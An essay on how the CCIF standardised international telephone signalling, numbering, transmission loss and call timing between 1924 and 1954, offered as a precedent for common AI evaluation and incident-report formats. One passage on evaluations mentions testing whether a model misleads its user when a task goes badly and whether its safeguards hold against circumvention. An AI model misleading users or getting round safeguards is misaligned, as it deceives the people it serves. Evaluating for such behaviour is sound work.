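# International telephone signalling standards before the 1960s as a precedent for shared frontier AI evaluation and incident-reporting standards

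## International calls before automation, and the AI standards problem

International telephone signalling standards are the rules that let switching equipment in one country seize a line to another, pass on the number being called and clear the line when the callers have finished. Europe's telephone services managed without most of these standards for decades because operators did this work by voice. Between 1938 and 1954 an international committee of telephone engineers, the CCIF, chose between two rival signalling systems that would let machines do it. The committee belonged to what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

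Governments and AI companies test powerful AI systems and record what goes wrong, but each tends to use its own format. They could agree on shared formats first, through a body like the ITU, as the telephone services did with their signals. Whether this would work depends partly on why automatic international calling came so late. The lack of an agreed standard may have delayed it, but so may war, politics or a shortage of lines between countries.

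### Placing a call abroad, 1924 to 1938

A telephone exchange is where an operator or a machine connects one line to another. A circuit is the path between two exchanges. CCITT's *Yellow Book* (1981), a later volume of international telephone rules, defines a circuit as "the whole of the facilities" that directly connect the two exchanges, and classes it as international when they are in different countries. Each circuit carries one conversation at a time, so the number of circuits between two cities limits how many calls can take place between them at once.

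In 1924, European international telephone service in practice linked only neighbouring or nearby countries, generally over bare overhead wires vulnerable to the weather, according to *Le Comité Consultatif International Téléphonique (C.C.I.F.)*, a history of the committee by Georges Valensi, who served as its general secretary. By then the United States already had a commercial line from New York to San Francisco.

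Nine years later the British Post Office opened a new international exchange in London, with 93 operators' positions for the Continent and 28 for radio calls to the rest of the world. The Post Office Electrical Engineers Journal (1934) describes how the exchange handled a Continental call. A London subscriber first reached the trunk exchange, where an operator passed the caller to a recording operator on a line for English, French or German. The recording operator wrote the details and the time of booking on a ticket, warned the caller of any abnormal delay, and let the caller hang up. The ticket went by pneumatic tube to the switchboard position for the country being called, where staff kept tickets in order of booking. When a circuit came free, the operator there called the distant exchange and asked for the foreign subscriber. Wonders of World Engineering, a popular work, also describes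 this step. The operator then rang the London caller back, connected the two, supervised the call until it ended, and began the disconnection.

Coloured lamps showed the staff how long the wait would be. White meant 30 minutes, green 45, red an hour, and white and green together an hour and a half. All three lit together meant an indefinite delay.

Booked calls were waiting for a free circuit. Faster switching would not have added a line to Paris or Rome, though it could have helped at the margin, since operators tied up a circuit while they fetched the two parties. From 1925, the CCIF studied how to recover the time lost when subscribers answered slowly. Service could also become quicker without dialling. In September 1933, British Official Wireless' *Telephone Calls* reported a new inland switchboard at which the operator who took a call connected it straight through to its destination,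 and promised similar service to Europe's big cities within weeks. The journal's 1934 account still describes tickets, ring-backs and delay lamps, so booked calls evidently continued on at least some routes.

All of this was manual operation, with an operator at each end. The CCITT volume describes one variant in which the operator in the called country also interpreted between the foreign operator and the subscriber. In semi-automatic operation, an operator in the calling country works the foreign switches and reaches the subscriber without a second operator, although the formal definition also covers dialling through to an operator abroad. Electropedia's *semi-automatic (telephone) operation (in international service)* (1992), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, classes this as a form of manual operation. It would have seemed manual to the caller too, who still had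 to ask a person for the number. In automatic operation, the caller dials the foreign number without an operator.

The first of these two changes is already a large one for the equipment. Two operators who misunderstand each other can repeat themselves or try another language, but a switch in Zurich that receives an unfamiliar signal from London fails to act on it. Valensi writes that semi-automatic working obviously demands very detailed coordination between the lines and the automatic switching plant of different countries.

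### Why a telephone call differs from a telegram

Even the manual service needed a good deal of agreement because, as Valensi explained, a telephone call has to be complete from end to end before either party can use it. A telegram, by contrast, is a material object that one country's telegraph service can hand to the next by any route and any method, and neither sender nor recipient will notice or suffer if the transfers are quick. *The first five years of the International Advisory Committee* (Valensi, 1929) had made the same argument with a letter in place of the telegram.

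The London to Rome circuit was complete only when all its repeater stations worked at the same moment, at levels that suited their neighbours. According to Wonders of World Engineering, the circuit ran for some 1,300 miles and passed through 27 of these stations, which amplified the fading speech current: two in England, ten in France, five in Switzerland and ten in Italy. A clerk in Paris could have set a telegram for Rome aside for ten minutes and then keyed it again on different apparatus, but nobody could hold and resend live speech that way.

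Valensi concluded from this that lines and equipment in different countries must share certain essential characteristics, that staff must maintain them under uniform instructions, and that operators must know in advance every step needed to connect two subscribers and release the equipment afterwards. He wrote that each pair of subscribers poses a problem of transmission, maintenance and operation. He also calculated how the number of possible pairs grows with the range of telephone lines. If the range increases by a factor *k*, the area within reach increases by *k*². If telephones are spread evenly, the number of subscribers also increases by *k*² and the number of possible pairs by *k*⁴, so doubling the range multiplies the possible calls by sixteen.

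Because common rules for lines and exchanges cover every pair at once, engineers never had to solve sixteen times as many separate problems. The arithmetic shows only that case-by-case arrangements become impractical as the network spreads.

The contrast with telegraphy also needs qualification, since telegraph services had their own trouble at borders. Semaphore lines, which relayed messages by sight between towers with moving arms, spread across Europe from the 1790s but stopped at national frontiers. ITU's *50 Years of Excellence* (2006) attributes this as much to the different code vocabularies of the national systems as to the secrecy of the military and political messages they carried. A clerk with both codebooks and permission could still have carried a message across, but this remedy was not available for telephone calls.

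### The administrations

The parties to these agreements, known as administrations, were the state bodies or government-recognised private companies that ran each country's telephone service. Most European countries had only one, because states that ran the post generally took on the telegraph and, through it, the telephone. *A Hundred Flowers Blooming or Old Wine in New Bottles?*, by Noam and Kramer, traces these combined services back to the postal monopolies of the absolutist monarchies.

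In December 1880 a British court made the link explicit by ruling that a telephone was a telegraph, and a telephone conversation a telegram, under the Telegraph Act of 1869, according to BT's *private and municipal telephone companies*. Private companies continued to operate under licence from the Post Office, which bought out the last large one in 1912. In the United States, the federal government put telephone lines under the postmaster general in August 1918 but returned them a year later, as Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* relates. Long-distance service stayed with a regulated private company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T).

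Nineteen European administrations met in Paris on 28 April 1924 and founded the committee that became the CCIF. Its opinions were recommendations that members were invited to follow as far as they could. Technical journals had called for a stronger body, a central office that would standardise equipment, unify working methods and handle the finances of expansion. Valensi thought a central office would be a mistake because European states wished to keep control of the telephone service within their borders. Sceptics, whom he quotes, replied that a few general recommendations could never run so complicated a system, and compared the plan to a ship sent to sea without a captain.

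By Valensi's account they were wrong, for a reason that bears directly on AI. The people who drafted the recommendations came from the organisations that would apply them, so there was goodwill from the start. Valensi was the committee's own secretary and may have exaggerated the harmony among engineers. But regardless of goodwill, an administration could put into effect at home what its delegates had accepted in Paris, because it ran the exchanges and instructed the operators.

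The small number of administrations also helped, though even nineteen form 171 possible pairs. Many of those pairs had no telephone service between them in 1924, but negotiating separate terms for each new connection would have been a lot of work. By 1925 the committee was working on a standard agreement for opening service between any two countries. It also began consulting AT&T, which was not a member, in 1925 for its long-distance experience, and in 1928 it opened its plenary assemblies to private operators recognized by their governments. The ITU merged the CCIF with its telegraph counterpart in 1956 to form the CCITT, whose work passed in 1993 to the ITU's current standards arm, ITU-T, according to ITU's *Fifty Years of Excellence in Telecommunication/ICT Standards*.

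### Frontier models, evaluations and incidents

AI has no administrations in this sense. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available. "General-purpose" means one trained system can write software, answer medical questions, translate and, when connected to other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier moves, so an unchanged model can fall behind it within months. Competing companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and several may work in the same city. Their models can work without connecting to one another.

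An evaluation is a structured test of a frontier AI system. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it misleads its user when a task goes badly. Still others test how well its safeguards hold against attempts to get around them. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent researchers also run evaluations.

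Results can be impossible to compare even when everyone has worked carefully. Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 100 software-security exercises, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving any exercise on a single try. The first laboratory allows one try per exercise and reports a score of about 10%. The second allows ten independent tries and counts an exercise as solved if any of them works. The chance of failing all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the second laboratory reports about 65%. A third laboratory tests a much better model, which has a three-in-ten chance on each try, but allows only one try per exercise. It reports about 30%, less than half the second laboratory's score for the weaker model.

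A reader who knows the number of tries can interpret a test result correctly, so the useful unit is the evaluation record, which is the result together with the settings that another party needs to interpret or repeat it. In Valensi's terms, a test result is closer to a telegram than to a telephone call. One laboratory can send it to another in any format, and the recipient can take the time to translate it, but only if the settings are included.

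An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. An incident report is the account somebody files afterwards. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a pharmacist notices in time, the event belongs in a register that includes near misses but not in one limited to actual harm. Adding the two registers' totals together would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

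### Three kinds of standard

The telephone engineers' work included standards that did quite different jobs, and the differences carry over to AI.

An interface standard lets separately built parts connect. In December 1924 the committee considered which single frequency to use for one type of signalling current that exchanges sent down international lines. A signal has no effect if the equipment at the far end responds only to a different frequency.

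A measurement standard makes results from different places comparable. Each administration checked the quality of subscribers' telephones against its own reference apparatus, and there was no common basis for comparing one country's apparatus with another's. The committee therefore adopted a master reference system, known by its French initials as SFERT. AT&T built the European set and gave it to the committee, which opened its laboratory in Paris in June 1928. An identical system in New York was intended to calibrate American apparatus. Results also depended on the testers, because much of the testing relied on one person speaking and another listening. According to Valensi, the committee studied how to allow for testing teams' different amounts of practice, how to check the hearing of recruits, and what correction to apply for each language so that clarity tests from different countries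 would be comparable. Valensi elsewhere praised "that sovereign and impartial judge, the testing instrument" for its power to settle disputes between telephone and electric power engineers. The work on SFERT suggests how much parties may have to agree on before an instrument can settle their disputes.

A reporting standard lets people combine records from different organisations. In 1929 the committee commissioned a model table for observations of traffic on the main international circuits, and a model form for heads of exchanges to send each other the results every month. The form let the exchanges at the two ends of a circuit compare their figures, though calls would still have gone through without it.

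Engineers discover a bad interface quickly because calls fail, but a mismatch in measurement can last for years. Scores of 65% and 30% appear to be on the same scale even when they are not, and incompatible records cause no trouble until someone tries to add them up. AI evaluation and incident reporting mostly lack standards for measurement and reporting. SFERT and the monthly traffic form are therefore closer precedents for AI evaluation records and incident reports than the CCIF's long choice between signalling systems, which concerned an interface.

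## What exchanges had to agree before dialling abroad

On a manual call, the two operators could settle almost everything by talking, from which line to use to when to disconnect. Semi-automatic working removed the operator in the called country, so the exchanges had to pass the same information as electrical signals whose meanings engineers in both countries had agreed in advance. Besides a shared signalling system, dialling abroad also required common country codes, rules for sending calls through third countries, a limit on how faint a call could become, and a way of timing calls for payment.

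### A call from Rome to Düsseldorf

Suppose an operator in Rome dials subscriber 12 34 56 in Düsseldorf, and the call passes through Zurich. Engineers call this use of a third country's exchange transit. The signals below belong to System No. 4, which the CCIF standardised in 1954. CCITT's *Blue Book, Volume VI* (1966) sets out the system in its 1964 form. Its two tones are x, at 2040 hertz (cycles per second), and y, at 2400 hertz. In the code, a capital X or Y stands for about 100 milliseconds of the corresponding tone, and XX or YY for about 350 milliseconds. P stands for about 150 milliseconds of both tones together.

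The Rome exchange first seizes a free circuit to Zurich by sending PY, the transit seizing signal, which connects equipment at Zurich for calls going on to another country. The terminal seizing signal, PX, would connect equipment for calls to Swiss subscribers. If the two exchanges assigned these codes differently, a call for Germany would reach the equipment for Swiss calls. If Zurich did not recognise the signal, it would not respond, and the Rome equipment could abandon the attempt after 10 to 30 seconds.

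Once Zurich has a free register, the device that stores the digits while the exchange sets up the call, it replies with a proceed-to-send signal. Here the signal is Y, which prompts Rome to send the country code, 49 for West Germany. The other version, X, prompts the sending exchange to leave out the country code and send a language digit, which indicates the language for any operator who has to help, and then the number within the country. If Rome mistook Y for X and used a language digit of 2, it would send 2 211 12 34 56. Zurich would treat the first three digits as a country code, and the call could go to Senegal, which is 221 in the CCITT's 1964 list.

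Each digit consists of four short tones, each either x or y. Counting x as 1 and y as 0 gives the digit in binary, so 4 is yxyy (0100) and 9 is xyyx (1001). Each tone lasts 35 milliseconds, with 35 milliseconds of silence before the next, so a digit takes 245 milliseconds. If two exchanges agreed on all of this except which tone counts as 1, a 9 would arrive as 6 (0110) and a 4 as 11 (1011), the code for calling an operator.

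Zurich acknowledges the 4 with a short y, meaning that Rome should send the next digit. After the 9, Zurich has enough digits to choose a route, and it returns a short x, meaning that Rome should stop. Zurich then seizes a circuit to the German exchange with PX, the terminal signal, and disconnects its own register from the call. The German proceed-to-send signal, X, travels through Zurich to Rome, and Rome sends the rest of the number directly to Germany. The CCITT calls this end-to-end signalling.

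From this point a short x means "send the next digit" instead of "stop", and the German exchange returns it after each digit. The Rome equipment therefore has to record which proceed-to-send signal it received last. Equipment that still treated x as "stop" would send nothing after the language digit, and the call would fail.

After the last digit, Rome sends xxxx, the end-of-pulsing signal. Without it, an exchange in a country whose numbers vary in length has to work out from the first digits how many to expect. In exceptional cases, it waits 4 to 10 seconds to see whether another digit arrives. The German exchange then returns P, the number-received signal. If it has no free line to Düsseldorf, it returns PX, the busy-flash signal.

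When the subscriber picks up, the German exchange sends PY, the answer signal. This confirms to the operator in Rome that the call has succeeded. In automatic working, it also starts the charge to the caller and the timing for the accounts between countries. Without the signal, the caller would not be charged, but the call would probably be short, because the CCITT recommends that the originating country release a connection if no answer signal arrives within two to four minutes.

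When the called subscriber hangs up, the German exchange sends PX, the clear-back signal. The signal must not permanently cut the speech path at the Rome end, because the subscriber may only have pressed the switch-hook for a moment. In automatic working, the originating country's equipment stops the charge and disconnects the call if the caller has still not hung up one to two minutes later. If the signal were lost, a caller who had left the receiver off the hook would go on paying.

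The operator in Rome ends the call by withdrawing a plug, which sends PXX, the clear-forward signal. Both Zurich and the German exchange must act on it, so Zurich has to keep the forward path open until the signal has ended. If Zurich disconnected as soon as it recognised the signal, the German exchange would receive only a fragment and would keep the national part of the connection engaged until a timer released it, two to three minutes after its clear-back signal.

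The last signal is PYY, the release-guard, which the far end of each circuit returns once it has disconnected its equipment. The near end keeps the circuit out of use until that signal arrives. The circuit would stay blocked after a single call if the far end never sent the signal, and a near end that did not wait for it could seize the circuit for a new call while the far end was still clearing the old one.

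PX has several meanings in this sequence. Sent forward, it seizes a circuit for a terminal call. Sent backward, it means "busy" before the call is answered and "hung up" afterwards, and on an idle circuit it blocks new calls. Engineers therefore had to agree on the direction and order in which exchanges sent tones, as well as on the tones themselves.

### Tones on the speech path

Operators on manual circuits already used a tone to call the operator at the other end, and could say everything else to each other. In 1934 the CCIF provisionally chose a 500 Hz current for this tone, interrupted 20 times a second. Amplifiers and carrier equipment, which puts several conversations on one pair of wires, passed 500 Hz without difficulty, and the interruptions made the signal easier to distinguish from a voice. Operators had to send the tone for at least two seconds, in which time System No. 4 can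 send eight digits, not counting the acknowledgements.

Both are examples of voice-frequency, or in-band, signalling, in which the tones travel over the channel that carries speech. CCIF's *Programme général d'interconnexion en Europe et dans le bassin méditerranéen* (1949) adopted this method for semi-automatic circuits and advised against separate signalling channels in international service. The CCITT later gave several reasons for using it. The tones work on any type of line and can cross a transit exchange without conversion. They also test the line, because a broken speech path stops the signals and the call does not go through, whereas an exchange using a completely separate signalling channel could connect two people over a broken path.

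The drawback is that the receiver has to stay on the line throughout the conversation, since either party may hang up at any moment. A voice contains many frequencies, and a syllable may briefly put enough power at the signalling frequency to trigger the receiver. The equipment may then register a signal that nobody sent and cut off the call.

Engineers reduced this risk partly by using high frequencies, because speech has least power above about 1500 Hz. After tests in London, Paris and Zurich in 1946 and 1948, they concluded that the tones had to be at 2000 Hz or higher unless the signals were unduly long. But they could not make up for losses along the line by sending high tones loudly, because strong signals leak into neighbouring channels. The CCITT allows 750 microwatts for a short signal at 800 Hz but only 250 at 2400 Hz, and half as much for each tone when two are sent together.

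A guard circuit gives further protection. It responds to sound outside the signalling frequencies and holds the receiver off when there is enough of it, since a voice usually contains other frequencies and a genuine signal does not. Under the CCITT's test of a good guard circuit for System No. 4, ten hours of normal speech should cause, on average, no more than one false detection of both tones together lasting longer than 55 milliseconds. If the guard circuit is too sensitive, noise on the line can block real signals. It must also recover quickly enough that a disturbance ending 30 milliseconds before a signal does not make the signal unreadable.

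Longer tones are also easier to distinguish from speech, which seldom holds one frequency for long. System No. 4 ignores a compound tone until it has lasted between 60 and 100 milliseconds, and it waits between 160 and 240 milliseconds before accepting a long single tone. Very long signals would be safer, but sending a tone interrupts the speech path, so a long answer signal would cut off the first words of the person picking up the telephone.

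The compound tone P allows shorter signals because speech is much less likely to produce two particular frequencies together than to produce one of them for the same length of time. P comes first and prepares the receiver for the single tone that follows. The digits have no such prefix because exchanges send them before the conversation begins, when there is little speech to mistake for them.

P also operates a switch that cuts the line beyond the receiver, to keep the rest of the signal out of the next circuit. No more than 55 milliseconds of the compound tone may pass through before the cut, and the receiver on the next international circuit does not respond to anything shorter than 60 milliseconds. The 5-millisecond margin exists only if both exchanges keep to their limits.

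National networks caused a similar problem. Many controlled their switches with their own tones, which could cross the border and operate switches in another country. From 1954 the international committee recommended that new national in-band systems let no more than 35 milliseconds of any signal pass into another country. An administration that wanted to dial abroad therefore had reason to change equipment it used mainly for domestic calls.

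### One frequency or two

System No. 4 had a rival design, which used a single tone of 2280 Hz and later became System No. 3. The CCIF studied both designs from 1946 to 1949, compared them in trials until 1954, and standardised both at its Geneva assembly. ITU's *CCIF* dates the assembly to 4–13 October 1954.

With only one frequency, the designers could not use a compound tone, so they distinguished signals by length and rhythm. In the one-frequency code that the CCIF adopted for the trials in 1949, X stands for 80 to 120 milliseconds of tone and XX for 500 to 750. The two-frequency trial code had a short compound tone, C, of 40 to 60 milliseconds, and a longer tone, P. The table compares some of the signals with those in the 1964 specification.

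| Signal | One frequency, 1949 | Two frequencies, 1949 | System No. 4, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal seizing | X | CX | PX |
| Transit seizing | XX | CY | PY |
| Answer | X | PY | PY |
| Clear-back | X repeated, with pauses | PX | PX |
| Clear-forward | XX, pause, XX | PYY | PXX |
| Call for an assistance operator | X | PXX | PYY |
| Release-guard | XX, pause, XX | PYY | PYY |

The one-frequency clear-forward signal has two long tones with a pause of 80 to 120 milliseconds between them, so it takes between 1.08 and 1.62 seconds. The two-frequency version of 1949 takes between 0.36 and 0.56 seconds. Using two frequencies instead of one therefore saved most of a second each time an exchange cleared a call.

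The two designs also sent digits differently. The one-frequency system used a method from teleprinters, machines that send typed text by wire. Each digit began with a start signal, followed by four 50-millisecond intervals of either tone or silence. The receiver checked the line 75, 125, 175 and 225 milliseconds after the start, and its timer had to run within 1% of the standard speed. Since silence carried information, a brief loss of tone could turn one digit into another. In the two-frequency system, every element was a tone, so the same fault left a gap that matched no digit. Its receiver also acknowledged each digit before the next one was sent.

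The one-frequency design, System No. 3, needed only one tone generator and a receiver tuned to one frequency, but it was weak on transit traffic. The 1949 code included a transit seizing signal, but according to the CCITT, System No. 3 was studied only for terminal traffic, meaning calls that end in the country at the other end of the circuit. Administrations used it only for such calls, on the European continent, and in 1964 the CCITT decided that in principle new connections should not use it. System No. 4 could work over two or three international circuits in a row. Both systems needed one-way circuits, on which only one end could start a call.

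An exchange equipped for System No. 3 or System No. 4 could not rely on its receivers to work with the other system. A System No. 4 receiver must accept tones within 15 Hz of 2040 or 2400 Hz and ignore tones more than 150 Hz from both. The System No. 3 tone, at 2280 Hz, is 120 Hz below 2400 Hz, so the specification allows a receiver either to respond to it or to ignore it. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply and build equipment that behaved differently.

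The last two columns of the table show that the clear-forward signal and the call for an assistance operator swapped codes between 1949 and 1964. The two signalling frequencies stayed the same. If an exchange still using the 1949 code had sent a clear-forward signal to one built to the 1964 specification, the far end would have called in an operator instead of disconnecting the line. A request for an operator would have disconnected the call. In practice, the exchanges would probably not have got that far, because the old seizing signal began with a compound tone of at most 60 milliseconds, which the new receiver would normally have ignored.

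The CCIF tried to prevent equipment from going out of date in this way. In its 1949 programme, it told administrations buying new signalling sets for manual circuits to get their partners' agreement and choose sets that would meet the coming semi-automatic specification. They could then convert the circuits later without replacing the sets. The advice helped only administrations that could wait for the specification, which was five years away.

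### Numbers and routes

Before a switch in Zurich could send a call on to Germany, the countries on either side of it had to use the same number for Germany. The CCIF's programme recommended a standard list of country codes for semi-automatic calls. It also asked each administration to plan its national numbers so that long-distance callers always reached a given subscriber by the same number.

Letters complicated this, because some countries used them in subscribers' numbers while many others had dials with figures only. The CCIF wanted operators to have conversion tables. The CCITT gives the example of a London subscriber, MOUntview 1234, whose international number was 44 1 608 1234. This number assumes a dial with the letter O at zero. American dials put O with the 6, so a caller in New York who dialled the letters would have sent 668 and reached the wrong subscriber or none. Callers from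 abroad also had to omit the initial 0 that British callers dialled before a long-distance number, because it was only needed to reach the trunk network from within Britain.

The routes came from the General Interconnection Programme. The CCIF's Montreux assembly prepared the first version in 1946, covering 1947 to 1952, and its Paris assembly replaced it in 1949 with a version covering 1949 to 1952. *Fundamental toll-switching plan for Europe of the Comité Consultatif International Téléphonique* (1949) describes the first version as requiring international transit. Operators in the originating country were to control the calls at first, and subscribers would dial each other later.

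The CCIF's ideal was for a typical European call to use at most two international circuits, with one transit exchange between them, as the call from Rome does. The national network at each end was to add no more than two long-distance circuits in nearly all cases. Every transit centre had to be able to reach every other directly or through one more centre. In principle, each country was to have a single transit centre.

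For manual traffic, the programme distinguished three types of route. Operators tried the normal route first, which administrations chose mainly for its sound quality. At busy times or during a partial breakdown, they could also use an auxiliary route, which crossed the same countries unless the parties agreed otherwise. For a total interruption or a serious fault, there was an emergency route, which could cross different countries. If the normal route from Rome to Düsseldorf ran through Switzerland, an auxiliary route would usually do so too, while an emergency route might run through Austria.

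Semi-automatic exchanges needed a version of these rules that a machine could follow. The programme allowed administrations to split the circuits linking two countries into one group for terminal calls and another for transit calls. When all the terminal circuits were busy, a terminal call could overflow to a transit circuit. If a transit centre had no free circuit in the required direction, it was to connect the call to an operator or a recording that named the congested centre. The CCIF was also considering a busy signal, and System No. 4 later had one.

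Without a common plan for overflow, exchanges could send a call in circles. If Zurich was short of circuits to Germany, it might pass the call to Vienna, which might pass it back if it was short too. An operator would quickly notice the loop. System No. 4 partly replaces that check by letting the originating exchange abandon a call after too many transit proceed-to-send signals.

The programme also gave administrations a common basis for deciding how many circuits to provide. Its two tables differed in how many calls they allowed to be "deferred", meaning that the operator who took the request could not connect them within two minutes. The first table, for general use, allowed about 20% of calls in the busiest hour to be deferred. At that level, five circuits could carry 266 minutes of traffic in the hour, out of a possible 300. The second table allowed about 7%, which reduced the traffic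 five circuits could carry to 205 minutes. The CCIF recommended moving towards the second standard wherever new cables made extra circuits affordable.

Overflow allowed the same number of circuits to carry more traffic. Under the stricter table, two separate groups of five circuits carry 410 minutes between them, but one group of ten carries 475, because when one half of the group is full, calls can use the other. Two administrations could share circuits in this way only if their exchanges followed the same overflow rule.

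The decisions remained with governments. The CCIF described the programme as a recommendation to help administrations make agreements with each other as sovereign parties. Rome and Zurich still had to negotiate over their own circuits and measure the traffic on them at both ends during the same periods.

### How faint a call could become

A call loses power in every telephone, line and exchange it passes through. The CCIF limited the total loss between two subscribers on the same continent to 4.6 nepers, or 40 decibels, measured against SFERT, its master reference system. Each 10 decibels is a tenfold fall in power, so a loss of 40 decibels leaves one ten-thousandth of the original power.

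The programme divided the total among the parties:

| Part of the connection | Nepers | Decibels |
|---|---|---|
| Sending country's network | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| International circuit | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Variation in the international circuit over time | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Receiving country's network | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 40 (rounded) |

The division is easy to check because losses in logarithmic units add up. If the loss in the sending country were 2.6 nepers instead of its share of 2.1, the total would rise to 5.1 nepers, or about 44 decibels, even if the other countries kept to the plan. The subscriber abroad would find the call too faint and could not tell which country was at fault. The shares also applied to the national lines leading to the international exchange, so this agreement, like the one on stray tones, governed part of each country's own network.

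Excessive loss could also disable the signals. A System No. 4 receiver works with tones up to 9 decibels above or below the expected level. Since the tones from Rome go all the way to Germany, the variations in both circuits count towards this margin. The signalling equipment sends at a fixed power, so it cannot compensate for a faint line as two people can by raising their voices.

### Timing the call and paying for it

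International calls created debts between administrations, because the caller paid in one country for lines and equipment in two or more. The committee had worked on this since its first meeting. Valensi records that in 1924 the assembly asked for a study of how to calculate international charges and how much minimum traffic to guarantee transit countries.

Dialling made the international accounts depend on a signal from the called country. The CCITT required that country's network to signal the moment of answer to the exchange where the call left the originating country. That exchange needed the signal to charge the caller and, in automatic working, to time the call for the international accounts. The originating country therefore kept the record from which it calculated what it owed other countries, but it could not produce that record alone, because only the called country's equipment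 could detect that the subscriber had picked up.

The two countries also had to agree on what counted as an answer. A subscriber might dial directly to a manual exchange abroad, where an operator picked up first and then rang the person the caller wanted. If the operator's reply produced an answer signal, the caller would pay for the wait. Under the CCITT's rule for automatic calls, the signal must come only when there is a reply from the called subscriber or from a special service that callers pay for. For semi-automatic calls, the signal may mark an operator's reply, since the operator in Rome can hear who is speaking.

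### Counting the agreements

A simple calculation confirms Valensi's rule that the number of possible pairs of subscribers grows with the fourth power of the range of telephone lines. If 1,000 subscribers are within reach of one another, they form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If the range triples and telephones are spread evenly, there are 9,000 subscribers, who form about 40.5 million pairs, or about 81 (3⁴) times as many.

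Signalling agreements are between countries, however, so the number of pairs of countries is more useful. If every pair designs its own interface, *n* countries need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces. Four countries need up to six. If doubling the range brings the total to sixteen countries of similar size, they need up to 120, while a common interface is still a single design.

If each pair of the nineteen administrations that met in 1924 had used its own interface, there would have been 171 interfaces, with up to eighteen types of signalling equipment in each country. Every interface needs equipment at both ends, so the countries would have had to build and maintain 342 national versions, compared with nineteen under a common design. A twentieth country would have added nineteen more interfaces, whereas under a common design it would only have had to adopt the existing one. The CCITT said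 it standardised for a similar practical reason, to minimise the number of equipment types at any one exchange.

These figures are upper limits, because neighbouring countries could buy the same system from the same manufacturer, and many pairs had too little traffic to justify automatic equipment. Transit traffic also strengthens the case for a common interface. With separate interfaces, Zurich would have had to convert every signal between the Italian and German versions, including the answer signal on which the charge depended. The CCIF did not quite arrive at a single interface, since after 1954 an exchange that worked with both of its standard systems needed two types of equipment.

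## How the telephone committee chose between two signalling systems, 1924 to 1954

The CCIF set out to choose one signalling system for Europe but adopted two. It created a sub-commission on signalling in 1938, but the war interrupted its work. It later had ten countries test two rival designs side by side with ordinary callers. Both designs worked, and the trials gave no clear reason to prefer either. The administrations then reached a compromise based on the kind of traffic each expected to carry.

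### From a question to a recommendation

At their first meeting in 1924, the nineteen administrations gave each delegation one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counted as much as Germany's. They also set up a Permanent Commission to prepare the work between assemblies. Its eleven members, listed by Valensi, had seats because their networks were large or because calls between other countries passed through their territory.

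The Permanent Commission divided into sub-commissions of specialists, each handling a subject such as building lines or operating methods. Interested international bodies could send experts, who could speak but not vote. When a sub-commission had finished a draft, the committee sent it to all the administrations and private operators, and the next plenary assembly decided whether to ratify it. If ratified, the draft became a recommendation, which members were free to ignore.

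In 1926 the committee replaced the Permanent Commission with several standing commissions, later called study groups, each with its own field. Each assembly gave them numbered questions to study before the next assembly. Question 29 on the 1934 technical list, for example, was whether the 500 Hz calling tone was still the best choice for future circuits, given recent progress in selecting lines at a distance. A commission could answer with a draft recommendation or ask for more time, in which case the question usually reappeared on the next list.

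After 1936 the assemblies did little drafting. The main commissions met for a week to finish their texts, and the assembly then approved them in two or three days. This saved the heads of delegations from sitting through technical argument. Any delegate could still attend the main commissions that week, even if their country had no seat on them. Valensi describes the assembly's task in the 1950s as approving the drafts, with at most small changes of wording, or rejecting them.

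By then, assemblies normally met every three years, but the committee could take up a new question between them if twelve administrations agreed, according to the minutes in ITU's *XVIIth Plenary Assembly* (1955). The minutes also show that some old recommendations contained outdated figures or wording that engineers could read in several ways. The 1954 Assembly asked a working party from five countries to correct them.

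### Members, advisers and votes

AT&T began as an outside adviser. From November 1925 the committee invited it to send unofficial representatives to meetings. By 1954 the United States delegation consisted of one AT&T transmission engineer, according to the list of delegates.

Thirty-six countries attended that year. The Soviet Union sent nine people, and the head of its delegation chaired the meeting on protecting telephone lines from power lines and corrosion. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Japan, India, Pakistan and Australia also took part. The assembly that considered the choice of a signalling system for Europe therefore included countries from both sides of the Cold War and several far from the European network.

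Delegates usually tried to avoid putting disagreements to a vote. At the 1954 Assembly, the Soviet delegate proposed a question about telephone facilities for the press, and the Czechoslovak delegate also wanted the committee to study it at once. Most administrations preferred to leave the subject to the ITU's Administrative Council, and the Soviet delegate did not insist.

The delegates did vote on whether the CCIF should merge with the telegraph committee, with 21 in favour, 13 against and one abstention. The split did little harm because they were only giving an opinion, and higher bodies in the ITU would decide. A 21 to 13 vote for one signalling system would have been much less useful, because recommendations were not binding and the thirteen administrations in the minority could have installed the other system.

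The committee also dealt with doubtful proposals by trying them first. The 1954 Assembly discussed at length how to specify the quality of speech on international calls, using a new rating that covered noise and distortion as well as loudness. The proposed limit for 90% of international calls was 49 decibels: 24 for the sending country's network, 18 for the receiving country's and 7 for the circuit between them. The Assembly issued this limit as a provisional rule and asked administrations to apply it to their own networks and report any difficulties by 1 October 1955, after which it could become a recommendation. Three years before this Assembly, the committee had approved a much larger trial for signalling.

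### The signalling question before the war

Semi-automatic operation was already on the committee's list of questions in 1936. One operating question from that year's Copenhagen assembly was whether recent progress in automatic switching and the wish to save operating costs made it time to speed up international calls, as several countries had done with inland calls.

The question described how this might work between two cities with enough traffic to justify separate groups of circuits for calls in each direction, and with automatic equipment that could reach the subscribers at both ends. The two administrations could agree that an operator in one city would select the subscriber in the other. Where circumstances allowed, they could extend the arrangement to subscribers in networks beyond the second city. The question proposed agreements between pairs of administrations and did not mention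 a signalling system common to them all. The technical commissions received separate questions on trunk signalling and on automatic selection over trunk lines.

The answers to the technical questions were not ready for the next assembly, which met in Cairo in February 1938 because an ITU conference on telegraph and telephone regulations was starting there. The assembly therefore dealt only with operations and charges. It delegated its power to decide the urgent technical questions to a joint meeting of the commissions in Oslo that summer, on condition that members confirmed the results by post within two months, which they all did.

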